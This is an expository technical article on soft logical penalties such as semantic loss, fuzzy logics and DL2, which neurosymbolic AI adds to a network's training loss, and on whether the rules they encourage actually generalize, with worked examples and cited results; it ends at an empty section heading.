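# Soft logical penalties in training and whether the rules they teach generalize

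## What a soft logical penalty is and what it means for a rule to generalize

A soft logical penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows the more the network's outputs break a stated logical rule. The rule might be that an image belongs to exactly one class, or that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. The penalty is soft because it discourages violations without forbidding them. Soft logical penalties are part of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. Developers usually hope to use them to teach a known rule directly, instead of relying on the network to learn it from examples.

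Accurate networks often fail to learn such rules. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, tested a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored about 90% on a standard test. If one sentence entails a second, and the second contradicts a third, then the first must contradict the third. On unlabelled triples of sentences where the classifier's own answers met both conditions, it failed to answer "contradiction" for the first and third sentences about 46% of the time.

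### The training loss

A classifier turns an input, such as an image, into a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps to lower a number, the loss. The task loss measures how badly the network does on labelled examples. It is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. A soft penalty adds a second term:

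total loss = task loss + λ × violation

The number λ is the penalty weight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues use this form in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2018), with their own measure of violation, the semantic loss. A developer with several rules can give each one its own weight.

The violation has to be a number that training can reduce. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) uses a violation that is never negative, equals zero exactly when the rule holds, and has a gradient almost everywhere. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. For a rule "if P then Q", one simple measure of violation is the probability that P is true and Q is false. If the network gives P the probability p and Q the probability q, and the two are independent, the violation is p × (1 − q). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1,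 it is 0.81.

Computing this term requires only the rule and the network's outputs, so it works on unlabelled inputs. Li, Gupta and colleagues sampled 100,000 triples of image captions for their penalty and annotated none of them. Much of the method's appeal is that the rule supplies a training signal where labels are missing or expensive.

When λ is zero, the penalty has no effect on training. As λ grows, the network loses more task performance for the same reduction in violation, which is harmful if the rule is wrong. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), which trains with semantic loss on automatically generated rules, reports one rule that allowed only 2% of the output combinations that the correct rule allows. The generated rule excluded most of the labels in the training data, so the two terms of the loss conflicted.

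*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging a model to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. A loss penalty encourages compliance but permits trade-offs, and by itself it does not guarantee that future outputs will obey the rule, even if the rule is correct. Enforcement requires another mechanism, such as constrained inference or a hard constraint layer. Constrained inference imposes the rule when the model makes a prediction, while a hard constraint layer is an output layer that assigns zero probability to outputs that break the rule.

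### Logical terms and a running example

Propositional logic builds sentences from variables that are either true or false, using the connectives "and", "or", "not", and "if-then". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies a sentence if it makes the sentence true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments. For example, the rule that exactly one of ten classes is correct has ten variables and 1,024 assignments, of which ten satisfy it. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) contrasts the classical use of such sentences, where a program searches for a satisfying assignment, with the neural use, where training penalizes the network for outputting one that makes the sentence false.

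In "if P then Q", P is the antecedent and Q the consequent. The sentence is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is equivalent to "not P, or Q" and to its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P".

For example, *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers removed the labels from every training image of a 6 and kept the labels for the other nine digits. The only guidance about 6s was the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original image is a 6. During training, the network classifies each image twice, upright and rotated by 180 degrees. P is true when the network classifies the rotated image as a 9, and Q is true when it classifies the upright image as a 6.

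| P: turned copy classified as 9 | Q: image classified as 6 | "If P then Q" | What it means on an actual 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | the intended outcome |
| true | false | false | the only violation |
| false | true | true | a correct answer, though the turned copy got a wrong one |
| false | false | true | no violation, and no 6 recognized |

The bottom row is the right outcome for a 3, whose turned copy does not look like a 9. On an actual 6, it is a failure that goes unpenalized. P and Q are both statements about the network's answers, and training can change either of them. It can reduce the violation of 0.81 above to 0.09 either by raising q to 0.9 or by lowering p to 0.1. The second route is vacuous satisfaction, in which the rule holds because its antecedent is false, and the network has learned nothing about 6s.

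### Where the method comes from

Researchers used rules to shape models' outputs before applying them to deep networks. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, trained statistical models on unlabelled text while penalizing the distance between the model's predictions and the nearest distribution that met a constraint on average, such as that every sentence contains at least one verb. Bröcheler, Mihalkova and Getoor (2012), in *Probabilistic Similarity Logic*, developed a framework for uncertain reasoning about similarity in relational data. It grew into probabilistic soft logic, which Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) described in full in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*. In this logic, truth values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each if-then rule has a weight that determines how heavily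 violations are penalized. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, combined the two approaches. At every training step they shifted the network's predictions towards the rules to form a "teacher", then trained the network to match a mixture of the teacher's predictions and the true labels, a procedure called distillation. The losses of 2018 and 2019, including those of Xu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues, and Li, Gupta and colleagues, removed the teacher and added a measure of violation directly to the training objective.

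Doubts about whether the network learns the rule are nearly as old. Ganchev and colleagues warned that parameters which satisfy the constraints in training might not do so on a test corpus, and suggested adjusting the predictions to the constraints at test time too. Hu and colleagues later used distillation to teach a network that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B, and reported that distillation alone raised test accuracy from 87.2% to 88.8%. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, reran the published code from 100 random starting points and found an average gain of about 0.3 points. On the "A but B" sentences, distillation raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.2%, while imposing the rule on the finished network's predictions raised it to 89.6%. Most of the benefit came from enforcing the rule,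 and little came from what the network had learned. This is one rule on one small dataset, with only about 210 such sentences in the test set, but it shows how easily gains from enforcing a rule at prediction can be mistaken for gains from training.

### Four things that "the rule generalizes" can mean

In the weakest sense, a rule generalizes if it holds on new inputs of the same kind as those in training. For the digit network, these are new MNIST images, both upright and turned. The violation rate measures this as either the share of held-out inputs on which the network's answers break the rule or the average probability that they do. This test needs no labels, and it is informative because a network can satisfy a rule on its training images and break it on others.

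A stronger claim is that the network still follows the rule under distribution shift, when the inputs differ systematically from the training inputs. Li, Liu and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on USPS, a separate collection of handwritten digits, and again measured the violation rate. The rule itself may stop being true on the new inputs. If they included lower-case letters, a turned "b" would look much like a 9, and a network that followed the rule would call the letter a 6. Marra and colleagues note more generally that any benefit from encoded knowledge depends on whether that knowledge is still valid in the new setting.

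Neither measurement shows whether the rule holds for the intended reason, which is that the consequent is true on the inputs where the antecedent should be true. A violation rate counts only the second row of the table above, where the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. A network that never classifies a turned 6 as a 9 therefore has a violation rate of zero on both MNIST and USPS, even if it never answers "6".

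Li, Gupta and colleagues saw part of this problem and defined two rates. The global violation rate is the share of all inputs on which the model breaks the rule. The conditional rate is the same share, but counts only the inputs on which the model's answers make the rule's antecedent true. Their BERT classifier, trained without a penalty, broke the symmetry rule for contradictions on 18.6% of all test pairs, but on 60.3% of the pairs that it had called a contradiction in at least one order. A model could halve the global rate without changing the conditional rate just by answering "contradiction" half as often.

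*Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) also counts a rule only where its condition holds. It checks each prediction against a database of known facts, so a model is less able to avoid violations by predicting that the condition is false. When predicting missing family relations, two of the paper's models both placed the right answer among the top ten 97.8% of the time, but one averaged 426 contradictions per strict rule and the other 62.5. For the rule that a brother of someone's sister is that person's brother, the first model was wrong in 1,160 of 4,626 applicable cases in one run, and the second in 35 of 3,158.

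Conditional rates are not enough to test the digit network, because the network's own answers determine whether the antecedent is true. If it never answers "9" for a turned image, the conditional rate has a denominator of zero and is undefined. The test has to measure how often the network answers "6" on images that people have labelled as 6s. Li, Liu and colleagues report this share separately from the share of 6s on which the antecedent is false, and it stayed at zero under every earlier method they tried. The sentiment rule of Hu and colleagues is safer in this respect, because whether a sentence has the form "A but B" depends only on the text, and training cannot change it.

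The broadest claim is that the rule carries over to related uses that the penalty never covered. For the digit network, checking the contrapositive adds nothing, because the same two answers determine whether both forms of the rule hold. But a language model answers each question separately, so it might learn to accept that every bird is an animal and still say that some object that is not an animal is a bird. It might also apply the rule to the robins and sparrows in its training data but fail on a species that the penalty never covered. Testing this means counting violations or errors on new questions rather than on the original rule.

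Reuse can also expose concepts that were learned incorrectly. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, but represents pedestrians as red lights. Every decision to stop is correct, so measuring violations of the stopping rule would not reveal the confusion. If the same concepts are reused in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, nothing makes it stop for pedestrians, because it represents them as red lights.

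## Semantic loss: penalizing the probability of breaking the rule

Semantic loss turns violation into a probability. Treat each output of the network as the chance that a coin lands on "true", flip all the coins independently, and read the result as an assignment. If the network gives variable i the probability pᵢ, an assignment's probability is the product of pᵢ for every variable it makes true and 1 − pᵢ for every variable it makes false. Adding up these products over all the satisfying assignments gives P(rule), the probability that the random assignment obeys the rule. Then

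semantic loss = −log P(rule)

The loss is zero when the outputs are certain to satisfy the rule, and it grows without limit as P(rule) approaches zero. For "if P then Q", P(rule) is 1 minus the violation p × (1 − q). The earlier example with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 therefore has a loss of −log 0.19, or 1.66 in natural logarithms.

### The axioms

Xu and colleagues derived this formula from a list of properties they wanted a logical penalty to have. Three of these properties matter most in practice.

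- Monotonicity: if one rule entails another, the stricter rule never has the lower loss. "Exactly one class is true" entails "at least one class is true". For the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the stricter rule costs 0.54 and the looser one 0.24.
- Independence of syntax: two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule always have the same loss. This follows from monotonicity, because equivalent sentences entail each other.
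- Agreement with cross-entropy: if the rule just says that one variable is true, the loss is −log p, which is what an ordinary label would cost.

The last property makes labels a special case of rules. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to language models. The usual training loss for a text is the semantic loss of the rule that every observed word is an acceptable continuation. Only one assignment satisfies that rule, so no satisfiable rule over the same variables is stricter.

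Xu and colleagues also proved that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets all their axioms. But someone who wants a different kind of penalty can reject two of those axioms without contradiction. One requires losses to add up when two rules share no variables, and the other requires e^(−loss), for a suitable choice of scale, to add up when two rules cannot both be true. Together they come close to assuming that e^(−loss) is a probability computed from independent outputs.

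### Commitment, not truth

Three of the eight assignments satisfy the rule that exactly one of three classes is correct. The table gives the probability of each.

| Outputs | Only class 1 | Only class 2 | Only class 3 | P(rule) | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.444 | 0.81 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.504 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.582 | 0.54 |
| (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.005 | 0.812 | 0.005 | 0.822 | 0.20 |

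The last row has the lowest semantic loss whether or not class 2 is correct. If the image belongs to class 1, the cross-entropy for the same prediction is 3.0, but the semantic loss is unchanged because it doesn't use the label. It rewards the network for confidently predicting any one of the three classes.

The derivative of P(rule) with respect to one output is the probability of satisfying the rule if that variable is true, minus the probability if it is false. For the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the derivatives are +0.46, −0.39 and −0.38. A training step therefore raises the output for the leading class and lowers the other two, as it would if the leading class were the label.

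Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, proved a version of this for a loss closely related to semantic loss. They studied classifiers with a softmax output layer, which makes the class probabilities sum to 1, and a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the total probability of the allowed classes. With no other supervision, the allowed class that starts with the highest probability ends up with all of the probability. In their toy example, they trained a small network with 100 possible classes on a single input with three allowed classes. The allowed class with the highest initial probability ended up with all of it, although the training data did not favour that class over the other two.

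A semantic loss is also hard to interpret on its own. Delplanque and colleagues remark that a value of 0.31 does not show whether compliance is good or bad relative to the data. This is partly because some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. A network that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies "if P then Q" with probability 0.75, a loss of 0.29, but satisfies "exactly one of ten" with probability 10/1,024, a loss of 4.63. A loss near 0.3 on an if-then rule may therefore mean that the network has learned nothing about the rule. For this reason, Richardson and colleagues compare P(rule) with the probability of satisfying the rule by chance when they evaluate models.

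### Computing the loss

With n variables, the sum in the definition can have up to 2ⁿ terms. Computing it is a problem called weighted model counting. If every output is 0.5, each assignment has probability 1/2ⁿ, so P(rule) is the number of assignments that satisfy the rule divided by 2ⁿ. Counting those assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, which no known algorithm can do in polynomial time for every rule. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) showed that the gradient of P(rule) is as hard to compute as P(rule) itself. Even approximating the gradient with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard.

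Many useful rules have enough structure to avoid the worst case. One of Maene and colleagues' examples is the rule "(a or b) and (not b, or c)", with probabilities of 0.5 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.25 for c. Four assignments satisfy it, with a total probability of 0.475. Multiplying the probabilities of the two brackets would be quicker, but it gives the wrong answer, 0.509, because b appears in both brackets and so they are not independent.

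Splitting the rule into cases fixes this. If b is true, the rule requires c. If b is false, it requires a. The rule is therefore equivalent to "(b and c) or (not b and a)", and its probability is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition now gives the exact answer, for two reasons:

- The two sides of each "and" share no variables, so their probabilities multiply. Logicians call this property decomposability.
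- The two sides of the "or" cannot both be true, so their probabilities add. This property is determinism.

A program called a knowledge compiler rewrites a rule into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates with both properties. The network's outputs enter at the bottom, P(rule) comes out at the top, and a pass back down yields the gradient. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit. For the exactly-one rule over n classes, Xu and colleagues report that the circuit reduces the work from the order of n² steps to the order of n. However, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that the circuit can be exponentially larger than the rule in the worst case.

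If the same rule applies to every input, one circuit can be used throughout training. Compiling it can still take up most of the computing time. *XLOG* (2026), a system that compiles rules on graphics processors (GPUs), needs about a minute to build and verify a circuit from scratch for MNIST addition, a benchmark where the network sees images of digits and learns only from their sum. A program that didn't save the circuit would repeat that step on every pass through the data. Evaluating circuits was also slow, because their irregular structure is poorly suited to GPUs. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) rearranged them into layers that a GPU can process in parallel, and reported speedups of several orders of magnitude.

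Some methods don't use circuits. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) presents one that rounds each output to true or false, penalizes the parts of the rule that fail, and computes gradients as if there had been no rounding. One pass through the MNIST addition data took 22 seconds, compared with 2,565 seconds for DeepProbLog, which builds a circuit for every training example. The method's digit accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 98.4% for DeepProbLog.

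Random sampling, another shortcut, works worst at the start of training. The network's predictions are still uncertain then, so sampled assignments almost never satisfy a large, strict rule and provide no gradient. On MNIST addition with four-digit numbers, Maene and colleagues found that the sampled gradient became accurate only after about 700 training steps, once the network was confident. They also tested fast approximations on 33 counting problems that exact solvers handle easily, and none of the approximations could reliably raise P(rule).

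### Learning from unlabelled images

Xu and colleagues first tested semantic loss on image classification with few labels. They removed the labels from all but a small, balanced sample of the training images and added the exactly-one rule as a penalty with a weight of 0.005. The results are averages over ten runs for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with ten kinds of clothing. The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, come from a single run.

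| Dataset | Labels used | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | all | 99.34% | 99.36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 500 | 78.1% | 89.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 80.9% | 89.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | all | 89.87% | 89.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% |
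| CIFAR-10 | all | 90.96% | 90.92% |

On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training with the penalty on 100 labels gave higher accuracy than training without it on 1,000. These results were competitive in 2018. Ladder networks, a leading method of the time, scored 98.9% on MNIST with 100 labels but only 81.5% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues acknowledged that another method had already outperformed theirs by five points.

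The penalty does reduce the number of labels needed, but by somewhat less than the table shows, because the researchers chose the penalty weight using 10,000 held-out validation images whose labels are not counted in the 100. The results probably didn't depend much on the exact weight, since 0.005 was best or nearly best in every semi-supervised experiment, and the researchers reused their MNIST settings on Fashion-MNIST.

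Rewarding commitment is usually thought to improve accuracy because images of the same class form clusters. A network is confident about images far from its decision boundary, so making it confident about all the unlabelled images pushes the boundary into the gaps between clusters. This helps if the labelled examples have already put most of each cluster on the correct side. Xu and colleagues did not expect similar gains without a strong underlying classifier. They show a few clothing images that the original network confidently misclassified and the penalized network got right, so the penalty does not always entrench an error. This is probably because the network uses the same parameters for all images, so a correction learned from one can spread to others.

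The gain disappears when every label is available. The network then fits the training data almost perfectly, and confidently giving the right class already satisfies the exactly-one rule, so the penalty is close to zero. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* found something similar with more varied rules in 2026. When the automatically generated rule was equivalent to the correct one, semantic loss changed the mean F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by at most 0.02. The gains were concentrated on the most constrained tasks, such as sudoku, where they reached 0.11 to 0.15. The paper suggests that the ordinary classification loss was probably already making invalid outputs less likely.

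These image experiments provide very little evidence about whether networks learn rules. A classifier that picks its highest-scoring class always outputs exactly one class, so its answers never break the rule, with or without the penalty. The accuracy figures therefore cannot show a change in compliance.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so penalizing it encourages confident predictions without using any rule. Xu and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 100 labels and reached 96.3% accuracy, a gain of 17.8 points, compared with 19.9 for semantic loss. This comparison also indicates that most of the benefit of semantic loss came from encouraging confidence. The remaining two points may come from the rule or from the different shapes of the two penalties, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. *Mutual Exclusivity Loss for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*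 (2016) had already penalized indecision between classes and reported large gains on MNIST with as few as 80 labels.

A better test needs a rule that the network would otherwise break. Xu and colleagues ran such tests on rankings and paths, where networks trained without the penalty seldom produce a valid output.

### One valid answer or all of them

Semantic loss depends only on the total probability of the satisfying assignments, not on how that probability is divided among them. This makes little difference for the exactly-one rule, because independent outputs can reach a loss of zero only by giving one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0. It matters for other rules, such as "if P then Q". If q = 1 and p = 0.5, this rule is certain to hold, so the loss is zero even though the output for P is as uncertain as possible. Two later methods add opposite preferences about how the probability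 should be divided.

Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, add a penalty for indecision among the valid answers. They discard the assignments that break the rule, rescale the probabilities of the others so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy of the result:

H(Y | rule) = −Σ P(y | rule) × log P(y | rule)

The sum runs over the satisfying assignments y, and P(y | rule) is P(y) divided by P(rule). For the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three valid assignments have rescaled probabilities of 0.866, 0.093 and 0.041, and the entropy is 0.48. For the outputs (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the entropy is 0.07. The entropy in the if-then example above is 0.69, so training would now push p towards 0 or 1.

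The entropy is restricted to valid answers because minimizing plain entropy can make a network confidently wrong. If two mutually exclusive classes both have outputs of 0.7, the quickest way to reduce plain entropy is to raise both towards 1, which breaks the rule. The restricted entropy does not measure how much probability the network gives to invalid answers, so Ahmed and colleagues combine it with semantic loss. The same circuits compute both. On paths and rankings, the combination gave more valid and more accurate outputs than semantic loss alone.

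Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024), in *Semantic Objective Functions*, want the network to represent every way of satisfying the rule, so they penalize the distance between its distribution and the uniform distribution over all satisfying assignments. They measure this distance with either the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, or the Fisher–Rao distance, a geometric alternative. Either penalty is zero only when the two distributions match, whereas semantic loss is zero for any distribution that gives all its probability to satisfying assignments.

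They compared the methods on the rule that exactly one of two variables is true. The target gives each of the two satisfying assignments a probability of 0.5. When training started from near-certainty in one of them, semantic loss ended at a divergence of 4.01 from the target, while their own Kullback–Leibler penalty ended at 0.0005. This is expected from the definitions, since semantic loss is already almost zero at that starting point. When training started from a uniform distribution over all four assignments, the two methods ended almost equally close to the target, at 0.0011 and 0.0008.

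The model in that experiment could assign a probability to each complete assignment, but independent outputs cannot match the target. For three exclusive classes, the closest independent outputs by the Kullback–Leibler measure are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which have the highest semantic loss in the earlier table. On an unlabelled image, semantic loss therefore sharpens the network's guess, while the Kullback–Leibler penalty flattens it.

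Which is preferable depends on what the satisfying assignments represent. Zombori and colleagues distinguish problems where any allowed answer is acceptable from problems where only one is correct and the supervision does not identify it. A photograph of a digit has one correct label, so the network should eventually commit to one answer, but committing early is risky because its first preference may be wrong. Zombori and colleagues propose a loss that raises the probabilities of all the allowed answers while keeping their ratios fixed, so that the choice among them depends on other evidence.

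Mendez-Lucero and colleagues also trained image classifiers with the exactly-one rule and independent outputs, this time with labels. At the best penalty weights, the Kullback–Leibler penalty reached 98.4% accuracy on MNIST and 88.2% on Fashion-MNIST, against 97.8% and 87.8% for semantic loss. Both differences are small, and the Fashion-MNIST gap is within the reported margins of error. The penalty weight affected accuracy much more. Mendez-Lucero and colleagues tried weights up to 1, and at large values accuracy with semantic loss fell below 10% on both datasets, while accuracy with the distance-based penalties never fell below 94%, presumably on MNIST. They suspect that semantic loss is vulnerable to large weights because it has many minima. One minimum is a network that confidently gives every image the same class, which satisfies the exactly-one rule but is right about one time in ten.

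## Fuzzy and other differentiable logics: how the translation shapes what is learned

Fuzzy logic avoids the potentially exponential sum that semantic loss requires. It gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and computes the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts, one connective at a time, so the computation grows only with the length of the rule. But the result is generally not a probability, and it depends on which functions replace "and", "or" and "if-then".

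Logicians developed fuzzy logic for vague statements such as "this person is tall", where a truth value of 0.7 means partly true, not 70% likely. Developers who use it in training mostly ignore the difference and treat the network's output probabilities as truth values. The penalty is then 1 minus the rule's truth value, or the negative logarithm of that value.

### Three versions of the connectives

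A t-norm is a function that represents "and". The order and grouping of its inputs don't affect the result, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining any value with 1 leaves that value unchanged. "Not P" is usually 1 − p. "P or Q" then follows from "and" and "not", because it means that P and Q are not both false.

Fuzzy logics commonly define "if P then Q" in one of two ways. The first rewrites it as "not P, or Q". The second, the R-implication, gives it the largest truth value t for which "P and t" is no truer than Q. All the versions below agree with ordinary logic when p and q, the truth values of P and Q, are exactly 0 or 1.

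| Logic | "P and Q" | "P or Q" | "Not P, or Q" | R-implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(p, q) | max(p, q) | max(1 − p, q) | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise q |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, p + q − 1) | min(1, p + q) | min(1, 1 − p + q) | the same |
| Product | p × q | p + q − pq | 1 − p + pq | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise q/p |

Under Li, Gupta and colleagues' rule, if one sentence entails a second (A) and the second contradicts a third (B), then the first contradicts the third (C). Suppose the classifier gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The table uses the "not P, or Q" form, and its last row shows how fast the rule's truth value rises with each output.

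| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Whole rule | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.496 |
| Penalty (1 − truth value) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.504 |
| Derivatives for a, b, c | 0, 0, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | −0.56, −0.63, +0.72 |

### Where the gradient goes

Under Gödel, the truth value of this rule is the largest of 1 − a, 1 − b and c. Here that is c, so a small change in a or b does not affect it, and the training step raises only c. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) call such functions single-passing and prove that any combination of them is also single-passing, so at most one output receives a gradient from the rule, however long it is.

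When neither the minimum nor the maximum in its formulas takes effect, the Łukasiewicz value is 2 − a − b + c, and all three outputs receive gradients of the same size, however wrong each one is. When either takes effect, the function is flat and the gradient is zero. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, two outputs should both be 1 but start at 0.2. The Łukasiewicz "and" is zero there and stays at zero if either output rises slightly, so training cannot start.

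In a flat region, the penalty can also be zero even though the model's predictions break the rule. If a and b are both 0.6 and c is 0.2, the Łukasiewicz value of "A and B" is 0.2, so the rule counts as fully true and the penalty is zero. But a classifier that chooses the most probable answer would accept A and B and probably reject C, which breaks the rule. The product R-implication has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its penalty disappears once c reaches 0.36, which may not be enough to make "contradiction" the most probable of three answers.

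With the product operators and the "not P, or Q" form, the truth value is 1 − ab(1 − c). Its derivatives with respect to a, b and c are −b(1 − c), −a(1 − c) and ab, so every output normally receives a gradient scaled by the values of the others. The product works badly for a plain "and". The derivative of p × q with respect to p is q, and vice versa, so the gradients are weakest when both values are near 0 and both need to rise. Taking the negative logarithm fixes this because the loss becomes −log p − log q, so each output's gradient depends only on its own value.

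Each variable occurs once in the rule about sentences, so the product value, 0.496, is also the exact probability that independent outputs satisfy the rule. The negative logarithm of this probability, 0.70, is the semantic loss. The two methods give different values when a variable is repeated.

### Equivalent rules with different losses

Maene and colleagues' rule "(A or B) and (not B, or C)" is equivalent to "(B and C) or (not B and A)". With probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C, the two versions have these truth values:

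| Version of the rule | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A or B) and (not B, or C)" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| "(B and C) or (not B and A)" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The product value in the second row is 0.155 before rounding, so it is close to the exact probability but not equal to it. Semantic loss is the same for both versions.

The choice of wording also affects training. Under Łukasiewicz, only the first version has a gradient at these values. Under Gödel, the first version's gradient raises B until it passes 0.5, then reverses and pushes B back down. Van Krieken and colleagues optimized a rule of this form directly from random starting values and reached a full solution in 88.8% of cases. They report that gradient ascent always succeeds for the other form.

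Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, measured how well each logic preserves the truth of sentences that are true by definition. They averaged each sentence's truth value over all possible inputs, so a perfect score is 1. For "P or not P", Łukasiewicz scored 1, product 0.83 and Gödel 0.75. Łukasiewicz did best overall but scored only 0.75 on "if P or P, then P".

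Some of these defects are unavoidable. Ordinary logic requires "P and P" to have the same value as P, and Gödel is the only t-norm that meets this requirement. If P and Q have values p and q, with p at most q, then "P and Q" must be at least as true as "P and P", which is p, and no truer than "P and 1", which is also p. Its value is therefore p, the smaller of the two, so the gradient goes to a single input. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, cite proofs of a more general result, that no differentiable logic has every desirable property.

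### "For all" and "there exists" in Logic Tensor Networks

Many rules, such as "all ravens are black", apply to every object. Logic Tensor Networks, a framework Serafini and Garcez introduced in 2016, represents each object as a list of numbers and each predicate, such as "is a raven", as a neural network that maps the object to a truth value. To evaluate "for all", it computes the rule's truth value for each object in a batch and combines the results.

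Joining all the cases with "and", the obvious way to combine them, magnifies the weaknesses of each t-norm. The Gödel t-norm trains only on the worst case, which may be a genuine exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the Łukasiewicz t-norm has a non-zero gradient on only 1/n! of the possible inputs for n objects, which is half of them for two objects but fewer than one in three million for ten. The product of many values below 1 quickly becomes too small for a computer to represent, although summing their logarithms avoids this.

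Logic Tensor Networks normally uses generalized means instead. For truth values x₁ to xₙ and a number p of at least 1:

for all = 1 − (average of (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

there exists = (average of xᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

If p is 1, both formulas give the ordinary average, so "for all" and "there exists" have the same value. As p grows, "for all" approaches the minimum and "there exists" approaches the maximum. For four objects with truth values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, setting p to 2 gives 0.54 for "for all" and 0.78 for "there exists". Under "for all", the object at 0.1 receives the largest gradient, though the other three still receive some. Under "there exists", the gradient is larger for the objects that already have high truth values.

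Both formulas check the rule only on the objects in the batch. "All ravens are black" becomes a statement about the ravens in that batch, and its truth value depends on the batch. The penalty therefore provides no evidence about unfamiliar ravens.

### DL2: a loss that is zero exactly when the rule holds

DL2 starts from comparisons between numbers, such as "the probability of truck is at least the probability of dog". Fischer and colleagues translate rules directly into losses:

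- "x ≤ y" becomes max(x − y, 0), the amount by which x exceeds y.
- "x ≠ y" becomes a fixed positive number if x and y are equal, and zero otherwise.
- "And" becomes addition. A sum of non-negative losses is zero only if each of them is zero.
- "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if at least one factor is zero.
- "Not" has no function of its own. DL2 moves it inwards until it reverses a comparison, so "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x".

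The loss is therefore zero exactly when the whole rule holds. In the example where two outputs should both equal 1 but start at 0.2, the DL2 loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and gradient descent raises both outputs.

One of the paper's rules concerns photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with separate classes for baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The combined probability of these "people" classes must be either very low or very high, so that the network's output at least indicates clearly whether the photograph shows a person. If the limits are 0.05 and 0.95 and the combined probability is 0.3, the loss is 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.16. The gradient pushes the probability down at 0.3 and would push it up at 0.7. Like semantic loss on the exactly-one rule, this penalty pushes the network further toward whichever answer is already more probable.

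DL2 can also express rules about quantities other than probabilities, and it can search for inputs that violate a rule. But the size of its penalty depends on units. "21 ≤ 20" has a loss of 1 and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" has a loss of 1,000, although the relative error is the same. Equivalent rules have zero loss in the same cases, but their positive losses can differ. For example, writing a condition twice doubles its penalty. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) adds that only the fuzzy logics have an interpretation in terms of formal proofs.

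### Which translation trains the best network

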